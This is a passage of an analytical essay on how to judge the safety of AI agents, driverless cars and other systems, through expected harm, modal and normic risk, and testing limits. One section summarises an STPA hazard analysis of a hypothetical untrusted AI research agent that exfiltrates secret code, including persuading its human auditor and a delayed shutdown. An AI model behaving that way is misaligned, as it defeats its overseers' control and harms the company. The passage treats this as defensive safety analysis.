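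The term P(harm | unsound) is therefore crucial and the hardest to estimate. Ord and colleagues discuss the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth and its 6.5 billion inhabitants. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and that the chance of an error in the safety argument was as low as 1 in 10,000. Then the chance of disaster would have to be below 0.15% if there was an error. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

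They may have put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Someone who finds a mistake in an argument that a collider is safe loses a reason to think it safe but gains no reason to think it dangerous, so they are back to what they believed before reading it. If they already thought disaster extremely unlikely, they have no obvious reason to raise their estimate anywhere near 0.15%. Ord and colleagues respond similarly to a smaller worry, that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil. Nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. For the colliders, physicists had at least described possible mechanisms. The hospital agent could do harm without any exotic mechanism, because it orders drugs that can kill.

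Better evidence can reduce the doubt but never remove it. If experts find a second, independent argument for the figure of 1 in a million, and it also has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. The total falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any which did not evaporate would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that any still dangerous after that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. A second argument adds much less if it uses the same data as the first or shares an assumption with it, because both can then fail together.

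Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be mistaken. Suppose it raises an estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, but the original figure has a 90% chance of being right. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original.

### Where the doubt belongs

A Bayesian can accept all of this. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, and using it is a more careful way to calculate expected harm. On this view, the full probability of harm already includes doubt about the experts' estimate, so it was never 1 in a million.

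The reply works well for the hospital director. The developer claims that the agent would cause 0.001 deaths a year, and the staff it would replace cause 0.01. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer's analysis is badly wrong, in which case the agent would cause 0.1 deaths a year. Her own estimate is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.006, which is six times the developer's figure. The agent is still the better choice, but it becomes the worse one if she puts the chance of a serious error above about 9%. She can therefore have good reason to reject the developer's estimate even if low expected harm is all she means by safety.

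Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, argues in *Safety Is the Antonym of Risk for Some Perspectives of Risk* (2009) that Möller, Hansson and Peterson are right only if "risk" means a combination of probability and severity. On a broader definition, risk includes uncertainty about the consequences, and probability is just one way to express that uncertainty. Safety can then be the opposite of risk. The Society for Risk Analysis also calls safety the antonym of risk in its 2018 glossary, which Transportstyrelsen quotes in its slides.

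Aven's disagreement with Möller, Hansson and Peterson is mostly about the word "risk". He agrees that probability and severity leave something out, but includes it in the definition of risk rather than adding it to the definition of safety. The substantive dispute is with the Bayesian, who denies that anything is missing.

### Ten harms, or a small chance of a thousand

To settle whether the reliability of an estimate is part of safety, we have to compare estimates that already account for doubt. Suppose people will use each of two systems a million times. The first has a long record of one harm in every 100,000 uses, so it will cause about 10 harms. The second is new. It has a 99% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of having a hidden flaw that would harm someone once in every 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times in all. Its expected harm is also 10, and on present evidence a single use of either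 system has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm.

Many people would still call the first system safer. Their reason may be a dislike of large losses rather than of uncertainty. A third system, which contains a fair lottery, can test this. When the operator switches it on, it draws one of 100 numbered balls, and if it draws number 1 it will cause 1,000 harms, so the probability of disaster is known to be exactly 1 in 100. Anyone who dislikes the third system as much as the second is worried about the size of the disaster, like the people who thought an exploding chemical plant worse than a leaking one. Hansson (2005) calls it "normatively controversial" to weigh harms by their probability, but that objection applies equally to the lottery and the hidden flaw.

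People can look for the flaw before they rely on the system, which they can't do with the lottery. If the second system is flawed, it has only about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 3,000 trial uses without harming anyone. If it passes, the chance of a flaw falls from 1% to about 1 in 2,000, and the expected harm of the remaining uses falls from 10 to about 0.5. The operator could also start using the system and withdraw it permanently after the first harm. The expected harm would then be 0.01, because there is a 1% chance of a flaw, which would harm one person before the withdrawal. Testing can't improve the first system, whose failure rate is already known, so the uncertainty about the second system makes it the better choice by a factor of 1,000.

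Stopping after the first harm limits the damage only if someone notices that harm in time. If the system were a drug that caused cancer after 20 years, all million uses might be over before anyone fell ill. Stopping would also come too late if the flaw harmed everyone at once. The operator must also be willing to stop, which is harder for a hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

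For very reliable systems, learning from use is slow. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) apply the same formula as Ord and colleagues to systems such as aircraft, and mention the Boeing 737 MAX as one whose safety assessment proved badly wrong. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that a new system fails at most once in a billion uses, and sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. They can then claim only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that bound again comes from the 1% doubt.

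Bishop and colleagues also calculate how fast accident-free use removes such doubt. In their example, assessors begin 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. They need 1,000 uses without an accident before they can put the chance of an accident in the next use below 1 in 10,000. A system that failed every tenth time would have failed long before then, but 1,000 successful uses are weak evidence against a system that fails once in every few thousand. Operators therefore often introduce a new system in small numbers and watch it closely.

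A Bayesian can include all of this by comparing plans, such as "test first, then decide", instead of systems. But the Bayesian still needs a single probability for the hidden flaw, and the 1% may be little better than a guess. Some decision theorists prefer imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs by a range. If the evidence supports anything from 0.1% to 5%, the second system's expected harm without testing lies between 1 and 50. The first system's is 10, so the range doesn't settle which system has the lower expected harm.

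People who use ranges also need a decision rule. A cautious one is to judge each option by the worst expected harm in its range, which favours the first system, at 10 against 50. The drawback is that the result depends entirely on the top of the range, which is also a guess. If someone raises the upper limit from 5% to 10%, the second system looks twice as bad, even if nearly all the evidence points to 0.1%. A range is still more informative than a single number. A director who sees "1 to 50" knows that further tests could change her decision, which she would not learn from "10".

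People have long disputed whether it is rational to avoid uncertainty for its own sake. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random, many people would rather bet on red than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first makes sense only if someone expects fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they expect more than 30. These people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

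Such a preference can cost them money. Suppose someone holds two bets, one on black and one on "red or yellow". Exactly one will win, so together they guarantee $100. If this person pays $1 to exchange black for red, and another $1 to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", the new bets also guarantee $100 together, and the person is $2 poorer. A defender of uncertainty aversion can answer that a sensible person would look at both bets together, see that the uncertainty cancels out, and refuse to pay.

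That answer seems right, but it means that people should not judge uncertain options one by one. Suppose a regulator approves 100 systems like the one with the possible hidden flaw. If their flaws are unrelated, about one system will probably be flawed, and it is practically impossible that all will be. If all 100 are built on the same AI model and would share the flaw, there is a 1% chance that they all fail, causing 100,000 harms. The expected total is 1,000 harms either way. A regulator can reasonably worry more about the second case, though much of that worry is again about the size of the disaster.

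It is therefore hard to find a case in which uncertainty alone makes a system less safe, after setting aside the size of the possible loss and the opportunity to learn. Uncertainty more clearly affects what people can claim about safety. Suppose a regulator calls a system safe if it would actually cause fewer than 20 harms in a million uses. The first system's record shows that it meets this standard. The second system either meets it easily or fails it by a factor of 50. Its expected harm of 10 is below the limit, but a developer who announces that it is safe has a 1% chance of being badly wrong. Before the trials, the developer can honestly say only that it is probably safe.

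### Average loss in machine learning

Computer scientists adopted the definition proposed by Möller, Hansson and Peterson. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing or minimising both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, where "risk" means expected harm. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies the same definition to a wider range of systems, including surgical robots and self-driving cars. Both papers criticise the usual aim of machine learning for ignoring uncertainty.

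That aim is to make a model's average error small. Developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as patients' records together with the correct dose of a drug. A "loss function" gives each of the model's predictions a score for how far it is from the correct answer. If there are m examples with losses L₁ to Lₘ, training adjusts the model to reduce

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m

As the number of examples grows, this average approaches the expected loss in the population the examples came from. Minimising the average is therefore close to minimising expected harm, with prediction errors in place of harms.

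The calculation works only if the examples come from the population in which people will use the model. A developer who collects ten times as many records from the same two hospitals gets a more precise average for those hospitals, but may learn nothing about a third one where doctors treat different diseases. Nobody can detect this problem from the average loss alone. Varshney adds that developers may be unable to find out which population their examples represent, in which case they can't correct for the difference.

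Even with the right population, an average can hide errors in rare cases. Suppose a model is trained on 100,000 adults and 20 newborns, and gets the dose wrong for 1% of the adults and half of the newborns. Its overall error rate is 1.01%. A perfect record on newborns would have reduced that only to 1.00%, so training for a low average error rate barely rewards improvement on newborns. Where there are few examples or none, the model's answers depend on assumptions built into its design. The model may still be confident in those answers. Models that sort cases into categories are usually least confident near the boundary between two categories, and a case may lie far from any boundary simply because it is unlike anything the model has seen.

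Varshney also objects, correctly, that a model in use makes a limited number of predictions, so its actual losses may be much higher than the expected loss. This is ordinary bad luck and would happen even if everyone knew the probabilities. Another objection is that a loss function may not reflect how severe an error is. A common one squares the difference between the predicted and the correct answer, so a dose 10 milligrams too high counts the same as one 10 milligrams too low, although only the first may kill the patient. Developers could fix this with a better loss function. The unrepresentative examples and the rare cases are the real problems of uncertainty, because developers cannot solve them by changing how they score the examples they already have.

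A Bayesian would have the developer assign a probability to each population in which people might use the model and minimise the expected loss over all of them. Varshney and Alemzadeh keep risk and uncertainty separate. One method they discuss is training a model to do reasonably well in the worst of a range of possible populations. As with imprecise probabilities, someone has to choose the range, and if nobody thinks to include newborns, the method does not make a model trained on adults any safer for them.

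Varshney thinks only some models need this treatment. Applications he calls "Type A", such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, can change people's lives, and developers often have little evidence that their examples are representative. In "Type B" applications, such as choosing the top story for a news website, mistakes do little damage and developers can learn from billions of clicks, so minimising average loss is good enough. A general-purpose chatbot belongs to both types. It may recommend a film and suggest a dose of insulin, and its developer can have billions of conversations to learn from but very few in which a wrong answer would kill someone.

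## Whether a system is safe if it could easily have caused harm

Suppose the hospital agent orders ten times the correct dose of a sedative. The pharmacy's software and the pharmacist both miss the mistake, and a nurse notices it only because she has come back to the ward for her glasses. Nobody dies that year, and the developer's estimate of one death per thousand years may be right. Many people would still say the patient wasn't safe, because he nearly died. Some philosophers treat this reaction as a clue to what risk is. In their view, how safe people are depends on how easily they could have been harmed, which can differ from how probable the harm was.

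### A lottery and a racehorse

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued for this view in *Risk* (2015) by comparing two versions of a case. In both, an evil scientist has hidden a large bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time. In the first, the bomb will explode only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw, and the odds against that are about 14 million to one. In the second, it will explode only if three things all happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds against this combination are also 14 million to one.

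The two bombs have the same expected harm, since they would kill the same number of people with the same probability. Pritchard nevertheless considers the lottery bomb far riskier, because it would explode if just a few coloured balls fell in a certain way, whereas the racehorse bomb needs a series of bizarre events.

Philosophers describe this difference with "possible worlds", which are complete ways things could have been. A possible world is close to the actual one if little would have to change to get there. On Pritchard's "modal" account, the closer the nearest world in which a harm happens, the higher the risk of that harm. This suggests that a system is modally safe if it could not easily have caused harm, meaning that a great deal would have to change before it did.

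*In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) applies the idea to a nuclear power station. If the station has only one safety system, a disaster may be a close possibility even though that system is very unlikely to fail, because a single failure would be enough. A backup that takes over when the main system fails makes a disaster more remote as well as less probable.

Someone who cares only about expected harm would also install the backup, so that example doesn't separate the two views. Suppose instead that one station relies on a single valve with a 1 in a million chance of failing each year. Another has two independent valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a disaster happens only if both fail in the same year. Both stations have a 1 in a million chance of disaster each year, but on the modal account the station with two valves is safer.

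A good reason to prefer two valves is that engineers can learn from a failure that doesn't cause a disaster. If 100 two-valve stations run for ten years, about two valves will fail, almost certainly without a disaster, and engineers can find out why. At the station with one valve, the first failure causes a disaster. This explains why an engineer might share Pritchard's preference, but it doesn't show that distance from disaster matters in itself.

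Other people's reactions to the bombs only partly support Pritchard. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, asked 105 people in Britain about the two cases. The most common preference was for the racehorse bomb, but a majority judged the two equally risky. About one in three thought the lottery bomb was riskier.

Even that third may not have been thinking about closeness. Six balls falling is easier to imagine than the Queen suddenly speaking Polish, and people tend to overestimate the chance of things they can easily imagine. The respondents in that third may also have disbelieved the stated odds. A bookmaker offered Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 against a ten-goal win much like the one in the example. If all three events were that unlikely and independent, the odds against an explosion would be 125 billion to one. Anyone who suspected this could have preferred the racehorse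 bomb simply because it seemed less likely to explode.

### Harm that would need no special explanation

The modal account has a deeper problem with harms that actually happen. No world is closer to the actual world than itself, so the account implies that anything that happens was at maximum risk of happening. Ebert and colleagues imagine someone about to drill into a wall in a 1970s house in Western Australia. The risk that the wall contains asbestos is as high as it can be if the wall does contain it and lower if it doesn't, but the person drilling can't tell which is the case.

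*Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) adds a neighbour who has the same evidence about his own wall, which happens to contain no asbestos. The neighbour faces a lower risk on the modal account, although both men should take the same precautions.

Pritchard replies that the actual risk can differ from anyone's best judgement of it. The driller can reasonably judge that the risk is low and still be wrong, as people can be about any objective fact. O'Sullivan and Mace don't think this reply makes the account usable as a guide to action, and they cite a rejoinder from Martin Smith, one of Ebert's co-authors. Smith argues that, on the modal account, the driller can judge that the risk is low only if he can already judge that the wall contains no asbestos, in which case he has no need to ask about the risk.

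The same consequence sounds less strange when the word is "safe". If a drug kills a patient, people say that it turned out not to be safe for her, whatever its makers had reason to believe. The problem arises with systems that people use on a large scale. A fleet of cars that covers hundreds of millions of miles will injure somebody, so its risk of causing an injury over the whole period is maximal. The same is true of a much worse fleet that injures someone every day. Telling the fleets apart requires counting how many of their journeys ended in an injury or came close to one, which is a frequency.

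Ebert and colleagues offer an alternative based on what is normal. If the lights in a house start to flicker and the owner says "that's not normal", she means that there must be some special explanation, such as a fault in the wiring, and not just that flickering is rare. On their "normic" account, the risk of a harm is high if, given the evidence, the harm could happen without any special explanation. A win by the weakest horse by ten furlongs would need such an explanation, but a particular set of winning lottery numbers would not, because all combinations are equally likely.

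This account handles the case of the wall better. Asbestos in a house of that age needs no special explanation, so both neighbours face a high risk, whatever is in their walls. The account also fits the way people think about machines. When a pocket calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, its owner assumes it is broken. When a language model miscounts the tablets in a photograph, few people look for a special cause, because models are known to make such mistakes. On the normic account, a hospital that lets the model count tablets therefore runs a high risk of a miscount, even if miscounts are rare.

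*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, a draft article on how people should make decisions, raises two difficulties. One is that abnormal events may need no special explanation in abnormal situations. During a power cut, for example, one would expect a wrong dose. Ebert and colleagues can answer this because they judge normality by the evidence. Once the staff know that the power is off, a wrong dose is normal and the risk of one is high, which seems right.

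The other difficulty is harder to answer. Comparing risks requires ranking explanations by how special they are, and there is no obvious way to do so. For example, it is unclear whether a mistake by two tired nurses needs more explanation than a bug in the pharmacy's software. The modal account has a similar problem, since nobody has a scale for how much would have to change for the harm to occur. Probabilities can also be hard to estimate, but people can check them against a count of what happens.

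### When the far-fetched accident is the likelier one

Ebert and colleagues describe a third bomb, which will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up in a lottery. The odds against this are about a billion to one. On both the modal and the normic accounts, this bomb is as risky as the original lottery bomb and riskier than the racehorse bomb, because only six balls have to fall in a certain way and no combination needs a special explanation. Yet it is about 80 times less likely to explode than the original lottery bomb, and most people who had to face one of the three would surely choose it.

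A regulator who used the modal account to choose between systems could cause many deaths. Suppose one infusion pump gives a fatal dose when a single random glitch occurs, which happens once in a billion uses. Another does so only when three far-fetched faults coincide, which happens once in 10 million uses. The second pump is safer on the modal account because more has to go wrong before it gives a fatal dose. If hospitals use each pump a billion times, the first will kill about one patient and the second about 100. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues more generally that anyone who replaces probability with closeness or normality will sometimes choose the worse option, and over time will make the world worse.

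Both accounts also face a problem when dangers are added up. If each of several harms has a low risk, both accounts imply that the risk of at least one happening is also low, because the closest or most normal way for any of them to happen is the closest or most normal way for one of them to happen. Ebert and colleagues find this implication attractive because people often reason this way. A court convicts a defendant of theft if the prosecution proves each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and some regulators ignore every risk below a fixed threshold. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that these practices may need reform.

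Such reasoning is dangerous for a system with many possible failures. Suppose the hospital agent could kill a patient in 1,000 unrelated ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening a year. The chance that at least one happens is almost 10% a year. An assessor who dismissed each failure individually as far-fetched would approve the agent.

The draft article also objects that, on Pritchard's account, a harm that transformed the world would count as remote and therefore low-risk, because the resulting world would be very different from the actual one. People who worry that AI could cause human extinction would hardly accept that. But Pritchard measures how much would have to change for the harm to happen, not how much the harm would change. He considers the explosion in the lottery bomb case close, even though it would devastate a city.

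Few defenders of these accounts want to discard probability altogether. Ebert and colleagues concede that normality can't do everything people need from a notion of risk, and suggest that there are several legitimate notions. O'Sullivan and Mace agree, and argue that the right one depends on the context. Yang argues instead that modal accounts of luck, which is closely related to risk, reduce to probability.

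Judging by the pumps, a regulator should not let closeness override a well-supported probability. Closeness is more useful where deaths are too rare to count. Patients nearly die far more often than they die, so a hospital that records near misses can learn that something is wrong before anyone is hurt.

### Small changes and wrong answers

To use closeness in this way, people need to measure it. One possible template is a test of whether AI systems get easy questions right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly.

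The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Each model solved every family of questions at least some of the time, so they had the ability to do better. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

Applying this to modal safety is an interpretation, since Kelly and colleagues set out to measure reliability. But the parallel is fairly close. Repeating a question changes only chance events inside the model, and a variant changes only a detail of the question. If a model answers correctly and then fails under such a small change, it could easily have been wrong the first time.

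Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that makes random errors on 3% of questions will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed its original version in four tries. The 86% therefore can't be used to estimate how reliable models are on easy questions in general.

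The share of variants that fail is also a frequency, which helps Yang's case. A measure closer to Pritchard's idea would record the smallest change that makes a model fail, such as one altered word. Someone would still have to decide which changes are small, and a change that people barely notice may have a large effect on a model.

Whether a wrong answer causes harm depends on the situation. Miscounting tablets may kill a patient if no one checks, even though the same error with mugs would hurt nobody. To measure modal safety, a tester would therefore have to vary the whole situation, including the people and software that might catch the mistake.

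### Driverless cars on the freeway

With driverless cars, people can count the harm itself. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) describes an earlier comparison by Waymo. Waymo counted its driverless cars' crashes, whoever was at fault, and used police records from the same cities to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. It adjusted this estimate for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

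Modest errors in that adjustment could not explain an 82% difference. But Waymo produced the analysis itself, and injuries are a limited guide to deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so if humans had driven the 270 million miles, only about three deaths would be expected, too few for a precise comparison. The figure is also an average over many kinds of road. Waymo extended its service to freeways only in 2025, so most of its miles probably come from city streets.

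In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said similar incidents had occurred on May 18, and called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" to the public.

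Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company halted freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026 and paused them in its other markets too. Its cars kept running on city streets. California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

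At first sight, the regulator seems to have applied something like modal safety. Nobody was hurt, but construction workers are often on foot in such places, and one might easily have been standing in the way. The normic account also fits, because after the incidents in May, another one needed no special explanation.

However, the ban is also compatible with the expected-harm view. The regulator stressed that the incursions kept recurring, and repeated near misses are evidence that an injury is fairly probable. An overall average can hide such a danger. Suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 72, which is 82% fewer. If the cars also injured two construction workers, the total would rise to 74, still 81.5% fewer. The workers would have good reason to object, and a regulator who estimated expected harm separately for them would notice the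 danger.

An incursion also doesn't prove that an injury was close, because a car that drives past a row of cones may still brake for a person. Engineers could investigate this in simulation by replaying the incident with a worker a metre to the left or the car travelling slightly faster, and recording how small a change leads to a collision. This would test modal safety more directly than counting incursions.

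Apart from the freeway dispute, Waymo had issued two safety recalls by November 30, one for a defect that had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). US law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if their overall crash record is good.

### Better than the average driver

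The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that causing less harm overall than human drivers is not enough. A lower total can conceal a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but walking would become more dangerous.

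Koopman and Widen also think a company should not be able to offset its vehicles' negligent driving against a good average record, just as a person who runs a red light and hits a cyclist can't escape blame by pointing to twenty years without an accident. The average human driver is a fairly low standard in any case, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Waymo considers more than the average when it approves new software. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025), reviewers look at predicted collisions, how well the cars obey traffic rules, and how they behave around pedestrians and cyclists. A check on traffic rules could count entering a closed lane as a failure even if nobody is there. These criteria are sensible, but they did not prevent the incursions, which recurred despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026,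 *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The main reply to Koopman and Widen is that delaying driverless cars also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares introducing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures it modelled, introducing them earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. These results depend on assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, and an early series of crashes could turn the public against the cars.

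The reply is strong against anyone who would keep all driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect. It is weaker against California's ban, which left Waymo free to carry passengers on city streets while it worked on the problem. If the cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban may still lead to more deaths, but an average drawn mostly from city streets isn't enough to tell whether they are.

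## Failure modes that nobody foresaw

An estimate of expected harm covers only the failures that somebody listed. Anyone assessing a driverless car can think to check how it handles a closed construction lane, but assessors also miss some failures.

The hospital agent's developer may know about a failure without knowing how often it happens. For example, its staff estimate a 1 in 20 chance that the pharmacist overlooks an overdose, but the true figure may be much higher.

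The developer's staff may also miss a failure that somebody else could have listed. Suppose a hospital has two patients called Maria Silva with the same date of birth. The agent merges their records, and one of the women gets penicillin although she is allergic to it. Nobody on the staff thought of this, but any ward clerk could have warned them.

Sometimes nobody could have described the failure in advance. Doctors who took the first X-ray pictures in 1896 could not have listed cancer as a danger, because nobody yet knew that X-rays cause it. This differs from the mix-up of the two patients, which someone could have foreseen but nobody listed.

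Whether a failure counts as foreseen depends on how specific the description has to be. A cautious doctor listing the risks of X-rays in 1896 could have written "some injury we don't know about yet", but not "skin cancer". Nobody could learn from the vaguer entry what to look for, but they could include it in a calculation of expected harm.

### The missing term

To cover failures that nobody listed, the developer's sum needs one more term:

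expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ + u

Here u is the expected harm from failures missing from the list. Leaving u out amounts to setting it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Suppose the listed failures cause 0.001 deaths a year, and there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that an unlisted failure kills one patient. Then u is 0.02 and the total is 0.021, so more than 90% of the expected harm comes from failures the developer never analysed. The overlooked overdose is less of a problem because it is already included in the sum, and the staff can correct its probability as cases come in.

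The expected-harm view allows the extra term, but someone has to find a value for it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a cautious method. Assessors estimate the probability P(A) that the assumptions behind their calculation hold, and suppose that the system always fails if they don't. This gives an upper limit:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure | A) × P(A) + 1 − P(A)

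This limit is the formula that Ord and colleagues used, with failure assumed to be certain if the argument is unsound. It can work for a simple part, such as a valve that can only stick open or stick closed. If engineers are 99.9% sure that there is no third way to fail, they add at most 1 in 1,000 to the valve's estimated probability of failure. The limit is useless for the hospital agent, because the list of failures for a system that does so many things is almost certainly incomplete. P(A), the probability that the list is complete, is then close to zero, and the limit is close to 1. The developer has to settle for a rough estimate of u, and can try to reduce u by searching for failures missing from the list.

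### Searching for hazards step by step

A fault tree starts from a failure that someone has already thought of. Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find more possible failures. They study how people and machines control one another, as well as which parts might break.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent writes code, runs experiments and browses the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The company fears that it will send secret code to outsiders. The analysis has four stages:

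1. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. Here one loss is the theft of intellectual property, and one dangerous state is that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. Turning this round gives a rule, that the agent must not transmit such data.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back. In this company a weaker but trusted model checks the agent's work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious. A group of developers called the "blue team" maintains these checks and can shut the agent down.
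3. They go through every command on the diagram and ask four questions about how it could lead to a dangerous state.
4. They work out why each of these dangerous situations might arise.

The third stage gives these answers for the blue team's command to shut the agent down:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent keeps running while it sends out data |
| What if someone gives it when they shouldn't? | The team shuts down an agent that has sent nothing |
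| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted theft |
| What if it lasts for the wrong length of time? | The agent stays off long after the team has dealt with the problem |

Mylius then asks why the team might delay. In his scenario, the blue team detects an attempted theft, but the company is under pressure from competitors and wants to finish an important project. The team decides that closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the decision-makers underestimate how damaging a theft would be. The agent keeps running, and the theft succeeds.

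No part of the system broke in this scenario. The monitoring worked, and the off switch would have worked if anyone had used it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes it as a strength of the method that it can identify losses that occur even when every component operates properly. Mylius also found more technical routes to a theft, such as a software bug that leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, or the agent persuading the auditor to approve suspicious work.

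Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, but his evidence is limited. He took the scenario from Korbak and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. But Korbak and colleagues never meant the sketch to be exhaustive, and no second team analysed the same company without STPA. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is stronger evidence, although important defects are easier to recognise after the incidents have happened.

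STPA can't guarantee a complete list of failure modes. Its four questions cover every command on the diagram, but they don't help analysts notice a command or controller that the diagram leaves out. The 18 dangerous states also came from an earlier threat analysis, so analysts could easily miss any danger that it had missed. In a real company, the diagram would also have to be accurate. If it left out the agent's connection to the internet, analysts would not ask what the agent might do there.

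Some rules can cover failures that nobody has described. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the rule that safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities. If the model outgrows them, the company must strengthen them or restrict what the model does. Following this rule requires testing the model's capabilities, but not predicting how a stronger model would cause harm.

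### How much a clean test record supports

Tests can reveal failures that nobody foresaw, because testers only need to recognise a failure when it happens. But it takes many tests to show that a failure is rare.

Suppose the hospital agent makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction p of its tasks, and that one task has no effect on another. The chance of n tasks without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean record is unlikely, so testers can rule out every value of p that would make the chance of a clean record less than 5%. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which

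(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 clean trials, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the agent makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks. To claim a rate below 1 in 20,000, they need about 60,000 clean trials, or about 95,000 trials in total if one goes wrong. An agent that is safer than the claim can easily fail this test. If it makes a dangerous mistake once in 60,000 tasks on average, a third of the claimed limit, it still has a 63% chance of making at least one in 60,000 trials.

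Aircraft makers face much stricter limits. Some critical equipment must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini report that even that rate would leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But nobody can confirm by testing that equipment meets this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years.

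Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment with six programs to test whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the worst faults tend to show up first and the rest appear ever more rarely.

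Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They asked what someone with no other information should expect after a system has run for a time t without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for at least a further time x is

t / (t + x)

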